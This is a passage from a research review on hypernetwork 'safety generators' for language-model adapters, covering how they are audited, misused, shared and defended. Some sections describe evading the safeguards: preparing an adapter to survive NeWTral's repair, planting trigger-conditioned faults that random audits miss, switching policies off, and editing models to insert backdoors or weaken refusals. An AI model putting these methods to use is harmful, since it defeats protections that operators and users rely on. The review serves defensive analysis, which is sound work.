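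The patch is also not well suited to safety generators. The clean adapter that Huo and colleagues used for comparison was trained on math problems, which is unlikely to change refusals. A safety adapter is supposed to change them, so a clean one might show the same shift as a backdoored one. Building a patch also takes about 15 seconds, while a generator like Doc-to-LoRA produces an adapter in under one second.

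### Why a generator is harder to audit than an adapter

An adapter is a fixed set of numbers, so test results for one copy apply to every identical copy. But a generator's output depends on its input, so it could produce sound adapters for nearly every customer and a faulty one only for a particular combination of policies. Tests on the sound adapters would not detect the fault.

Suppose that a fraction $p$ of requests leads to a faulty adapter, and that an auditor generates $n$ adapters from randomly chosen requests and can always recognize a faulty one. The chance of missing the problem is

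$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-p)^n$$

If 1 request in 1,000 is affected, then 1,000 checks miss it with probability $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty adapter, the auditor needs

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

or about 3,000 checks. For small $p$, the answer is always close to $3/p$.

Real tests are less reliable. If each check catches a faulty adapter 85% of the time, roughly the rate Lelle's behavioral detector achieved with poorly matched phrases, the auditor needs about 3,500 checks. False alarms are a bigger problem. At the 2.2% false-alarm rate that Bulut measured for clean full fine-tunes, 3,000 checks would produce about 66 false alarms along with about three faulty adapters, and someone would have to investigate them all.

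This calculation also assumes that affected requests are as common in the auditor's sample as in real use. An attacker has an incentive to choose a condition that rarely occurs in the sample. If the condition occurs once in a million sampled requests, the auditor needs about three million checks, and if it never occurs, no number of checks will reveal the fault. An average rate can also hide a severe effect on one group. A fault that affects 1 in 1,000 requests overall could affect every request from one hospital.

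The generated adapter might have its own trigger. The auditor would then need to find both the right conditioning input and the right prompt. If random sampling finds each 1 time in 1,000, it finds both only 1 time in a million. With a detector that doesn't need the trigger, such as Bulut's output comparison, the auditor would still have to find the conditioning input.

The search is manageable when the generator has few possible inputs. With its eight policies, Compliance2LoRA can produce only 256 adapters, so a provider could check them all in advance. Bulut's reviews took about 12 seconds each, and at that rate checking all 256 would take under an hour. With 20 policies, the same reviews would take more than four months if done one after another.

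Checking each output just before use removes the need to guess which inputs are affected, although a trigger hidden inside the output could still escape detection. This is practical for NeWTral and HyperSafe, which run once for each adapter or model, so users can spend a few more minutes on testing. Checking every output is much less practical for an erasure system like UnHype, which writes a new adapter for every prompt. An auditor can instead test a random sample and the requests that an attacker would most likely target, but neither method can rule out a condition that only the attacker knows.

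## Evidence on turning a generator against its safeguards

People could misuse a safety generator without tampering with its training. An operator could turn protections off with a built-in control. Someone with a copy of the generator could use it to design an adapter that defeats it. Someone could also retrain a generator to remove safeguards instead of adding them. Researchers have tested the first two methods, but apparently nobody has published a test of retraining.

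### Switching a policy off

Compliance2LoRA generates an adapter from whichever safety policies the operator leaves on, so turning one off is ordinary use and is meant to make the model less strict on that subject. Pathmanathan and Huang tested their two models on harmful prompts, with the policy relevant to each prompt turned off. The table shows the share of answers that Llama Guard 3 classified as unsafe. For the DAN collection of jailbreak prompts, the paper reports the other two settings only by category, without an overall rate.

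| Prompts | Model | Original model | All policies on | Relevant policy off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-41K | 1.5B | 29.2% | 9.9% | 16.1% |
| STAR-41K | 7B | 20.0% | 2.4% | 9.1% |
| DAN | 1.5B | – | – | 33.0% |
| DAN | 7B | – | – | 13.2% |

On STAR-41K, turning off the relevant policy nearly quadrupled the 7B model's unsafe answers, but they were still less than half as common as with the original model. On both models, turning it off removed only about a third of the adapter's improvement. The policy-off figures come from a version of the generator that had completed only the first of two training stages. The fully trained generator may lose more of the improvement, because the second stage directly rewards the model for ignoring a policy that is off.

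The effect was probably limited partly because the other seven safety policies stay on, and many harmful requests break more than one policy. The original models also refuse some requests on their own, which is probably why safety hardly fell for violence. Answers to sexual requests in STAR-41K stayed safe too, even though the models reasoned about the sexual content policy less often.

Turning every policy off should return the model to roughly its original behavior rather than something less safe, because the training examples for a policy that is off come from the original model. However, the paper gives no safety rate for that setting.

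For example, the 7B model refused a request for details of a famous rapper's drug treatment when every policy was on. With the privacy and misinformation policies off, it gave dates for a relapse and three periods of treatment. Its reasoning described the details as uncertain and in need of checking, but its answer included no such caveat.

Providers have good reasons to want such a control. A sex education service needs different rules from a homework helper, and a crime novelist may need descriptions of violence that a children's app should refuse. With one fixed set of rules, a provider has to be too strict for some customers or too lax for others.

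The safety of this arrangement depends on who controls the switches. Users can't change them through a prompt, but an age-based setting is only as reliable as the age check. Anyone who takes over an administrator's account can also change the rules for every customer. A dishonest operator gains little from the switches, since they could run the original model without an adapter.

### Preparing an adapter to survive repair

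NeWTral, which translates the weights of unsafe adapters into safer ones, is vulnerable in a different way, because a publisher who downloads the translator can study what it does and design an adapter that is still unsafe after the repair. Arazzi and colleagues tested this, partly to confirm that the translator was what made repaired adapters safe.

The full test used one adapter that the translator hadn't trained on. The model answered 82.5% of harmful questions without any repair and 2.5% after a normal repair. When the publisher had prepared the adapter in advance, the repaired model answered 85.0%, so the repair achieved nothing. All three figures are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a test of only 40 questions. In that case, 82.5% and 85.0% differ by a single answer, but the difference between 2.5% and 85.0% is far too large to be chance.

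In a wider test on parts of six adapters, the preparation canceled only 48.9% of the translator's correction to the weights. A repair may therefore give no protection even when about half of it remains in the weights, so measuring how far the weights moved is a poor way to check whether a repair worked.

Arazzi and colleagues therefore claim only that NeWTral works on adapters whose publishers were careless or removed refusals on purpose without taking the translator into account. They don't claim that it stops a publisher who has the translator and designs an adapter around it.

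Someone who only wants harmful answers doesn't need this attack, because they can skip the repair. The attack matters when somebody else runs the repair and trusts the result. For example, a hub might repair every uploaded adapter and label it safe, or a hospital might repair a medical adapter before giving it to staff. Both could protect themselves fairly easily by asking the repaired model a few dozen harmful questions, since a model that answers 85% of them would fail at once. A publisher might get past that check by adding a backdoor that makes the adapter misbehave only after a trigger, but Arazzi and colleagues didn't test this combination.

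#### Whether to publish the translator

The result makes it harder to decide how to distribute a safety generator. Most users rely on someone else to share a finished translator, but sharing it openly also makes it available to any publisher who wants to defeat it.

The developers could instead keep the weights private and run the repair as a service. A publisher could still submit adapters and look at the results, but the service could limit and record these attempts. This would probably slow the attack, though nobody has measured by how much, since the test covered only a publisher with full access. But without a copy of the translator, outside researchers couldn't properly audit it for poisoning, and users would have to trust whoever runs the service.

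A reasonable compromise might be to publish the translator for research and screen uploads with a separately trained, private one. That would help only if adapters designed to evade the public translator are still caught by the private one, which is also untested.

#### Whether prepared adapters are easy to spot

Arazzi and colleagues found that preparing an adapter shifts it in an unusual direction, against the correction that the translator will apply. The adapter has to start out this way to end up unsafe after the repair. The cosine similarity between the publisher's change and that correction averaged −0.78 for prepared adapters and was never above −0.64 in the 28 pairs of matrices they checked. For adapters they had retrained with safety data, it averaged +0.53 and was never below +0.18.

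The two groups don't overlap, which is encouraging, but a host would have trouble using this separation. To calculate the publisher's change, the host needs the adapter from before the preparation, which a malicious publisher has no reason to share. The comparison could work for a tampered copy of a well-known adapter, because the original is public.

The test also did not compare prepared adapters with innocent updates, such as a law adapter that somebody has trained on more court cases, which is the distinction a host would mainly need to make. Innocent updates contain no safety data, so they might fall anywhere between the two groups. An attacker who knew about the check could also try to avoid it. Arazzi and colleagues present the pattern as a property of their attack and did not build a detector.

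### Retraining a generator for the opposite purpose

The claim that someone could retrain a safety generator to remove safeguards is an inference, but a fairly strong one. None of the training methods described earlier is specific to safe behavior. A generator learns to produce changes that fit its training examples, and the mathematics is the same whether those examples contain refusals or harmful answers.

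The closest measurements come from steering with individual vectors, not with the output of a generator. *Genesis Steering* (2026) reports that vectors that make models refuse harmless requests can also make them comply with harmful ones. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) warns that reversing a direction that improves safety may increase unsafe behavior. Sun and colleagues, who built HyperSteer, acknowledge that bad actors could use steering to get around a model's safeguards, but they report no test of this with their own system.

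Users may be able to misuse some generators without retraining them. HyperSteer accepts any written target, so a user could write a harmful one, though HyperSteer might not respond well because its training targets were mostly mundane. MEND edits a model to give whatever answer the user supplies, true or false.

Researchers have studied the malicious use of model editors in some detail, but mostly with editors that don't use a generator. *Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviews attacks that planted backdoors, bias and misinformation or weakened refusals. The attacks used four editors, none based on a hypernetwork. A later benchmark, *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), covers eight editors, none of which uses a trained generator.

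Mao and colleagues tested an editor called ROME, which calculates a change to a single weight matrix, on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It installed the attacker's answer 87–99% of the time. ROME scored only 41–50% on leaving unrelated answers unchanged, so a careful tester should notice something wrong, although Mao and colleagues describe such attacks as hard to detect.

The attacks on refusals are more worrying. In experiments by Youssef and colleagues, editing one unethical answer into a model led it to give more unethical answers on other topics. Narrow safety fixes don't seem to spread like this, so an attacker may need far fewer interventions than a defender. A tool for producing thousands of them would then be less valuable to the attacker.

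Speed would matter more to someone who wanted to alter many models or facts. Youssef and colleagues cite a comparison in which a trained MEND generator edited ten facts in a 7-billion-parameter model in under 7 seconds, while MEMIT, an editor that needs no generator, took almost 170 seconds. But the MEND figure excludes the time taken to train the generator. Few attackers would train one just to insert ten false facts, and they would be much more likely to use one they could download.

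This gives developers a reason to decide separately whether to release the code and the trained weights. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), a steering paper, released its code and prompts but withheld trained vectors and exact settings that could compromise a model's safeguards. Withholding a single vector may not delay anyone for long, since a skilled user can often make another with little compute. Withholding a generator would cause a longer delay because most of the compute goes into training it, but it would also keep the generator from the people it was meant to help.

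### How much misuse would add

How much risk a generator adds depends on what attackers can already do, and removing refusals from open models is already easy. Arazzi and colleagues tested NeWTral on public adapters, including five made to remove refusals. 10a Labs reports in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) that between January 2024 and March 2026 it identified 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately weakened their safeguards, along with 8,164 compressed copies that are easier to run on ordinary computers.

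Production has also become much faster without any generator. In late 2025, a developer released a tool that reduced the work to a single command. People published about 89 such models a month before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. One user covered 72 families of base models in 79 days.

A misused generator couldn't easily match that range, since each safety generator tested so far works on only one base model. Its advantage would be that it could produce a different adapter for each request, or adjust thousands of fine-tuned versions of the same model without a separate search for each. That might help someone who wanted a model to comply on one subject and behave normally on everything else, though ordinary fine-tuning can already do this more slowly.

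Faster production doesn't necessarily lead to more use, either. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended these models, and classified a quarter as explicitly malicious. Growth in new applications sped up in mid-2025, around the time of improvements in Ollama, a popular service for downloading and running models. The automated tool appeared several months later. If use was limited mainly by how easy the models were to run, generating more adapters would have had little effect.

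#### The loss of a fixed file

Someone with a generator can create an adapter when they need it and delete it afterwards. A host can scan an uploaded adapter, compare it with known harmful ones, or take it down, but it can't examine an adapter that never leaves the user's computer.

Scanning could also work less well on generated adapters that people do upload. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) describes a classifier trained to recognize bad adapters for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from their weights. The classifier made no mistakes on a small test set of adapters trained with DPO, a method that learns from pairs of answers. But it failed completely on adapters built directly from steering vectors, rating every one as healthier than every bad DPO adapter. The steering adapters were useless in practice because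 they made the model produce gibberish. Still, the result suggests that a scanner calibrated on adapters made one way can't be trusted on adapters made another way, such as by a generator.

How much defenders would lose depends on how well they use fixed files now, and they use them poorly. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, and the site had flagged only 16.5% of them as violating its content policy. Takedowns have a limited effect because copies survive under other accounts, in other formats and on other sites, as 10a Labs points out. The company counted an average of 2.4 compressed copies of each original.

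On-demand generation would therefore weaken hosts' screening of uploads, which already catches little. This could matter more if hosts began to scan uploads seriously. A host could also remove a malicious generator if its owner shared it publicly. That would stop more misuse than removing one adapter, unless someone had already copied the generator. But if the owner kept it on a private server and sold the adapters directly to customers, a public host might never see the generator or the adapters.

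## What theory and past failures say about relying on one generator

A generator takes a lot of compute to train but little to run, so users have good reason to share one. But a single fault in a shared generator, accidental or planted, can reach all of their models. Apparently nobody has studied such a failure in safety generators, so the evidence comes from probability theory, research on other shared algorithms, and one very large software failure.

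### When a shared generator pays for itself

NeWTral's costs give a rough idea of how many users it takes. On Qwen2.5-7B, Arazzi and colleagues took 1,033 seconds to safety-train an adapter, 565 to repair one, and 3.3 with the aggressive translator alone, which loses expertise. The translators learned from 64 pairs of adapters, or 128 in total. If each of those took 1,033 seconds to train, the outlay was about 37 hours, and the number of repairs needed to recover it is

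$$\frac{128 \times 1{,}033}{1{,}033 - 565} \approx 282.5 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{128 \times 1{,}033}{1{,}033 - 3.3} \approx 128.4$$

So NeWTral starts to save time at the 283rd repair, and the aggressive translator at the 129th. (The earlier estimate of about 140 repairs for NeWTral counted only the safe adapter in each pair.)

The calculation probably overstates the time it took to make the unsafe adapters, because they needed no safety data. Another method in the same comparison, which also used only domain data, took 414 seconds. Using that figure lowers the break-even points to 198 and 90 repairs. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the time spent training the translators, collecting 80 datasets and making the 16 test pairs. It also treats a repaired adapter as equal to a safety-trained one, although repaired adapters gave far more harmful responses.

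Even so, a company with ten adapters would clearly lose time by training its own generator, while a public hub with hundreds of thousands could make up the training time very quickly. Three hundred people with one adapter each would save time only if they shared a generator. Each generator works with only one base model, so the training must be repeated for every new base model. This gives users a reason to use the same few base models as well as the same generator.

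### The same average with a much worse worst case

Suppose 1,000 models each need a safety fix, and each fix has a 1% chance of failing. If every model gets its own fix and the failures are independent, about 10 fixes will fail. The standard deviation, which measures how far the result typically falls from the average, is about 3. The chance of more than 25 failures is less than 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that all 1,000 models depend on one fix. The average is still 10 failures, but there is a 99% chance that no model fails and a 1% chance that they all do. The standard deviation is about 100.

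Real cases fall between these extremes. If $N$ models each fail with probability $p$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two models' failures, the variance of the number of failures is

$$\text{Var} = N p (1-p)\,\big[1 + (N-1)\rho\big]$$

The standard deviation is the square root of this. For the 1,000 models above:

| Correlation between two models' failures | If one model fails, chance that another one does | Average failures | Standard deviation |
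|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 2% | 10 | 10.4 |
| 0.1 | 11% | 10 | 31.6 |
| 0.5 | 51% | 10 | 70.4 |
| 1 | 100% | 10 | 99.5 |

A correlation of only 0.01 more than triples the standard deviation. It is hard to notice between two models, but it adds up over half a million pairs.

When one generator writes all the fixes, the correlation between their failures would normally be below 1, because the generator writes different weights for different inputs. For example, it might fail on every legal adapter and work on the rest. The correlation for separately developed fixes would still be above 0, since developers tend to use the same public safety datasets and base models. The useful comparison is between these two correlations, and nobody has measured either.

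Whether the spread matters depends on how damage grows with the number of failures. If each failure does a fixed amount of damage, 10 expected failures are equally bad whether the fixes are independent or shared. But a hospital that can switch models after a single failure may have no alternative when a thousand hospitals lose the same protection at once. If damage grew with the square of the number of failures, expected damage would be about 110 units with independent fixes and 10,000 with a shared one.

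### Research on algorithmic monoculture

Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Some of their results apply to safety generators much better than others.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can make outcomes worse even when nothing unusual happens. In its model, two firms, in random order, each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas its own evaluator would have given it an independent ranking of the remaining candidates.

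They proved that, under two fairly natural conditions, there is always some level of accuracy for the algorithm at which each firm does better by using it, whatever the other firm does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither used it. The first condition is that when two equally good rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. The other is that a firm hiring second does better when the first firm chooses less accurately.

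The theorem depends on firms competing for the same candidates. Companies don't compete this way for safety fixes, because one company's adapter doesn't use up anything another needs. The theorem is therefore a poor argument against sharing a safety generator. Even for hiring, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derived a tight bound on the loss in a related market and found no grave risk to overall welfare. Raghavan has since argued, with Hedden, that critics overstate the problem. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), they conclude that several common objections fail and the others aren't decisive, and they warn against a quick analogy with single-crop farming.

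The research on correlated errors is more relevant. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measured how often every system in a group fails the same person, compared with what their separate failure rates would predict:

$$H = \frac{\text{observed rate at which all systems fail the same person}}{\text{product of the systems' failure rates}}$$

If three systems each fail 10% of people and their failures are independent, we would expect 0.1% of people to be failed by all three. If the observed share is 1%, it is ten times the expected share, so $H = 10$.

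Bommasani and colleagues trained groups of models on credit and census data, using either exactly the same examples for every model in a group or separate samples from the same source. Models generally failed the same people more often when they shared training examples. Individual error rates were almost identical in both cases, so testing each model alone would have missed the difference.

Sharing a base model had less consistent effects. Classifiers of celebrity photographs failed together more often when they were trained from scratch than when they were built on a shared model. On text, one method left 99.92% of the shared model's weights unchanged, but its classifiers failed together about as much as those from ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every weight. The proportion of weights two systems share is evidently a poor guide to how often they fail together. For safety generators,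 a shared safety dataset may matter as much as a shared generator. If a hundred companies each trained their own fixes on BeaverTails, those fixes could be less diverse than the companies think.

#### Correlated errors in language models

Using models from different companies also protects less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 language models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another. In the first set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. In the second set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they shared neither. One pair, from Google and Writer, chose the same wrong answer in 99.9% of cases,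 although the companies have no publicly stated connection.

How surprising these figures are depends on the comparison. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that any measure of monoculture relies on a choice of what independence should look like, and on which models and questions to include. Suppose that a question has three wrong answers and that models that err choose them 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. Two completely independent models would then agree on 54% of their shared errors, since

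$$0.7^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.54$$

Against that baseline, 60% looks unremarkable. For safety, though, it often doesn't matter why the models agree. If one misleading request fools every model, they all fail at once, whether because they share training or because the request would fool anyone.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measured shared weaknesses more directly. They estimated the smallest number of different attacks that would get every model in a pool to answer a harmful request. They then fine-tuned all the models on text from the same teacher model and measured again:

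| Pool | Original models | After training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | After further training on Claude Opus 4.6's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models, from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

In a third pool of ten small models, the number of attacks needed to break 85% of the pool fell by 15.0%, while the models' average individual robustness fell by only 5.3%. Testing the models one at a time would have underestimated the change. These numbers depend on how good the attacks are, because a better search might find an attack that breaks more models at once. Both drops are also measured against the original models, so part of each may come from fine-tuning in general, which can weaken refusals regardless of the teacher.

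A safety generator could have a similar effect because it applies what it learned from one set of safety data to every model it changes. The closest evidence is NeWTral's aggressive translator, which turned adapters from different fields into nearly identical ones. The cautious translator didn't, so sharing a generator doesn't always have this effect. A good test would repair 20 fine-tuned versions of one base model with a generator, repair another copy of each separately, and compare how many attacks it takes to break each group.

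### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that many large organizations run on their computers. On July 19, 2024, it sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows machines around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the number at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the effects were wide because so many critical services used the product. A safety generator with a small market share could likewise matter a lot if its users included hospitals and banks.

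According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one part of the software expected 21 inputs, but another supplied only 20. Earlier updates accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never needed to read it. The July update required a specific value, so the software tried to read an input that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

Several safeguards failed to catch this. The automated tests all accepted any value for the 21st input, as the earlier updates had. The program that checked new updates also assumed there would be 21 inputs, so it approved the faulty one. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists trust in that program and the success of four previous updates among the reasons for releasing the update. CrowdStrike released new versions of the software itself in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions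 behind, but they had no such control over updates like the one in July, which were only configuration data.

The parallel with safety generators is fairly close. A company might test a generator thoroughly and then apply its outputs without much checking, because it sees them as routine products of an approved system. If it also tests those outputs on the same kind of data that trained the generator, the tests may have the same flaws as the generator. A few months of good results wouldn't rule out a fault triggered by an input nobody has tried yet.

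The analogy is weaker in other respects. CrowdStrike's failure was obvious within minutes, and the company withdrew the update after 78. A model with a faulty safety adapter could answer a few dangerous questions for months before anyone noticed. CrowdStrike also sent the same file to everyone, while a generator might produce a bad adapter for only some of its users. Finally, removing a bad adapter can be as easy as deleting a file, whereas crashed computers are difficult to repair remotely. About 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online ten days after the failure.

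The incident was also accidental. An attacker who planted a fault in a shared generator would try to avoid causing anything as obvious as a crash.

### The case for one well-kept generator

Centralizing has advantages. Auditors have one system to examine, and when any user finds a fault, one correction can help everyone. If each company made its own fixes, it would have to find and correct its own mistakes, and many small companies would never look for them. Users of a shared generator can also pool money for testing that none of them could afford alone.

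These advantages could easily outweigh the correlation. Suppose separate fixes each have a 1% chance of failure, and better testing lowers that to 0.2% for a shared generator. Among 1,000 models, the expected number of failures falls from 10 to 2, although with the shared generator all the models would fail together. If damage is proportional to the number of failures, the shared generator does a fifth of the expected damage. If damage grows with the square of that number, the shared generator has to be about 90 times more reliable than the separate fixes to be the better choice. How damage grows depends on what the models do, so sharing makes more sense for a thousand homework helpers than for a thousand systems that give advice during the same emergency.

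Correcting the generator doesn't automatically correct the adapters it has already produced, however. Those stay in use until somebody regenerates them. That is easy for Compliance2LoRA, which can produce only 256 adapters, but harder when users have downloaded a translator, repaired their adapters with it and stopped using it.

### Hosting a generator or publishing it

An operator can run a generator as a service or publish it for anyone to download. The choice affects several kinds of risk:

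| | Hosted by one operator | Published for download |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Attackers don't get the weights, but customers have to send in their adapters or policies | Customers keep their material private, but attackers can study the weights |
| Outside scrutiny | Researchers see what the operator allows | Anyone can test it |
| Outage | New fixes stop for everyone | Existing copies keep working |
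| Corrections | Reach all customers quickly, as do new faults | Reach only the users who update |
| Control over policies | The operator can change them for everyone | Users can keep a version they trust, but changing its policies may require retraining |

Keeping the generator secret matters most for NeWTral, because a publisher who has the translator can prepare an adapter to survive the repair. Secrecy protects Compliance2LoRA less, because users can still try jailbreaks on the finished model.

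How much an outage matters depends on how often the generator runs. With NeWTral, an outage would only delay new repairs. If an erasure system that runs on every prompt went down, the company would have to either stop producing images or produce them without protection, and it should decide which in advance.

Control over policies may be the hardest problem to solve technically. Two researchers wrote Compliance2LoRA's policies on misinformation, privacy and six other subjects. That is fine for an experiment, but the operator of a hosted generator with thousands of customers would have a great deal of influence over what counts as misinformation, and a government might press that one operator to change the definition. Hedden and Raghavan find that considerations of agency give reasons both for and against relying on a single system. A single published set of rules is easier to learn and challenge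 than dozens of private ones, but customers who disagree with it have no alternative.

Publishing a generator only partly solves this. Aliev and colleagues have put HyperSafe's code online, so others can retrain it with a different idea of what counts as harmful. But retraining takes many fine-tuned models, which most users won't have. For a widely used generator, a hosted service that has outside auditors and lets customers keep using old versions seems better than a completely closed service or a download that nobody maintains.

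### Remedies, and how far researchers have tested them

Nobody has tested any of the following remedies on a safety generator that many users share. For some, there is related evidence from individual generators or ordinary software.

#### Independent checks of each output

The user can test each generated fix before relying on it. A small test is enough to find serious failures. If an adapter answers 10% of harmful questions, a test of 40 such questions will find at least one harmful answer 98.5% of the time. If it answers only 1%, the same test will miss the problem two times out of three. The test also needs harmless questions, to catch excessive refusals.

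The user should compare an adapter's results before and after a repair, and reject the repair if it makes the adapter worse, as NeWTral's did with two public adapters. This wouldn't rule out repairs that improve the average but make some individual answers harmful.

The check has to be independent enough of the generator that the two don't make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a language model acting as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. The effect was often stronger for models from the same company. Checks may also need retesting on each new model, since Li and colleagues found that how well a defense works depends on the model's architecture and on whether the model had already learned to refuse. Researchers have tested detectors on ordinary adapters, but apparently not on the outputs of a poisoned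 generator.

#### Limits on the size of a change

A developer could reject any generated change that moves the weights too far. NeWTral's experiments give good reason to doubt that this would make the outputs safe. Arazzi and colleagues compared their two translators with two others that they built as controls. The table shows how far each one moved the weights, as a share of the distance to the properly trained safe adapter, and averages over the four smaller models for harmful responses by Llama Guard's count:

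| Translator | Distance moved | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| First control | 25% | 51.5% |
| Cautious | 23% | 25.3% |
| Second control | 147% | 37.5% |
| Aggressive | 119% | 16.0% |

The cautious translator and the first control moved the weights about equally far but in different directions, and the control left twice as many harmful responses. Across 16 combinations of model and translator, changes that pointed more directly toward the safe adapter tended to leave fewer harmful responses (a correlation of −0.51). The size of the change had no clear relationship with safety once the researchers accounted for direction. Larger changes were, however, strongly associated with lost expertise (a correlation of −0.91 between size and retained knowledge).

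A size limit could therefore help protect a model's usefulness, but a small change in the wrong direction would still pass. The user can't check the direction the same way, because that requires the safe adapter the generator is supposed to replace.

#### Staged release and rollback

After the July failure, CrowdStrike began to release such updates to a small group first, then to progressively larger ones, pausing after each step to check for problems. It also gave customers more control over when they receive updates, and hired two outside firms to review its code and processes. Staged release would also suit a new version of a generator. If a fault affects every model, releasing to 10 models before the other 990 limits the damage to those 10. But a fault that affects one model in a hundred would not appear in the first group about 90% of the time, and a hidden backdoor could pass through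 every stage.

Some generators make it easy to roll back a fix. HyperSafe never changes the fine-tuned model, so a user can detach the side network. But this brings back a model that answers harmful requests. A user should instead return to the last version of the fix that worked, or take the model offline. To be able to roll back with NeWTral, a user needs to keep the original adapter and every repaired version.

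#### Signed provenance

A digital signature on a generator shows who published it, but not whether its training data was clean. Signing is more useful if it also covers each output and records which version of the generator produced it and from what input. If someone discovers a fault in version 3, every user can then check whether their adapter is affected.

Signing is well established for ordinary software, but none of the work on safety generators tests a recall.

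#### Two generators trained separately

A second generator helps only as far as it makes different mistakes. If each of two generators fails on 1% of models and the failures are independent, both fail on the same model only 0.01% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3, the figure is

$$0.01^2 + 0.3 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 \approx 0.31\%$$

This is about 30 times worse than independence would suggest, though still three times better than a single generator.

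Experiments with computer programs suggest that failures can be substantially correlated. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) summarizes a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which 12 language models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than expected by chance, and a majority vote among five programs gave less than half the improvement expected if failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus also found many shared failures among 48 programs that AI agents wrote to the same specification.

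Two generators would probably need different safety data as well as different developers. NeWTral's two translators don't qualify, because both learned from the same pairs of adapters. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) studies the theoretical limits on how far training can reduce the errors that accurate models share. It also cites earlier work showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. A developer may therefore be able to choose a second generator partly for its disagreements with the first.

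Combining the outputs is also difficult. Two HyperSafe side networks could run together, with the system refusing whenever either one flags a prompt. This would catch more harmful requests, but if each network wrongly blocks 4% of harmless ones, together they could block up to 8%. Two adapters are harder to combine, because averaging two good adapters may not produce a good one. It may be simplest to use one and keep the other in reserve. Either way, a second NeWTral of the same kind would roughly double the upfront work, and so the number of repairs needed to make up for it.

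#### A fallback for unfamiliar inputs

A generator normally returns an output for any input of the right shape, even one unlike anything in its training data. A safer system would first compare the input with the training data and generate nothing if it looked too different. HyperSafe, for example, could measure how far a new model's activation fingerprint is from those of the models it was trained on. If the distance were too great, the user could use a general filter such as Llama Guard, train a fix separately, or leave the model offline.

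For some inputs, a plain error message would be enough. When NeWTral leaves matrices of the wrong rank unchanged, it could show one so that the user doesn't mistake the result for a repaired adapter.

The threshold would be hard to set, because one that is too strict would make the generator decline most of the new cases it was built for, and one that is too loose would let dangerous cases through. The distance would also have to predict actual failures, and it might not, since HyperSafe did almost as well on a reading test when its training included no reading tasks. An attacker could also design an input to look familiar, so this kind of fallback would mainly protect against accidents. Researchers could test it with fairly little effort by checking whether the failures they have already recorded came from the most unusual inputs.
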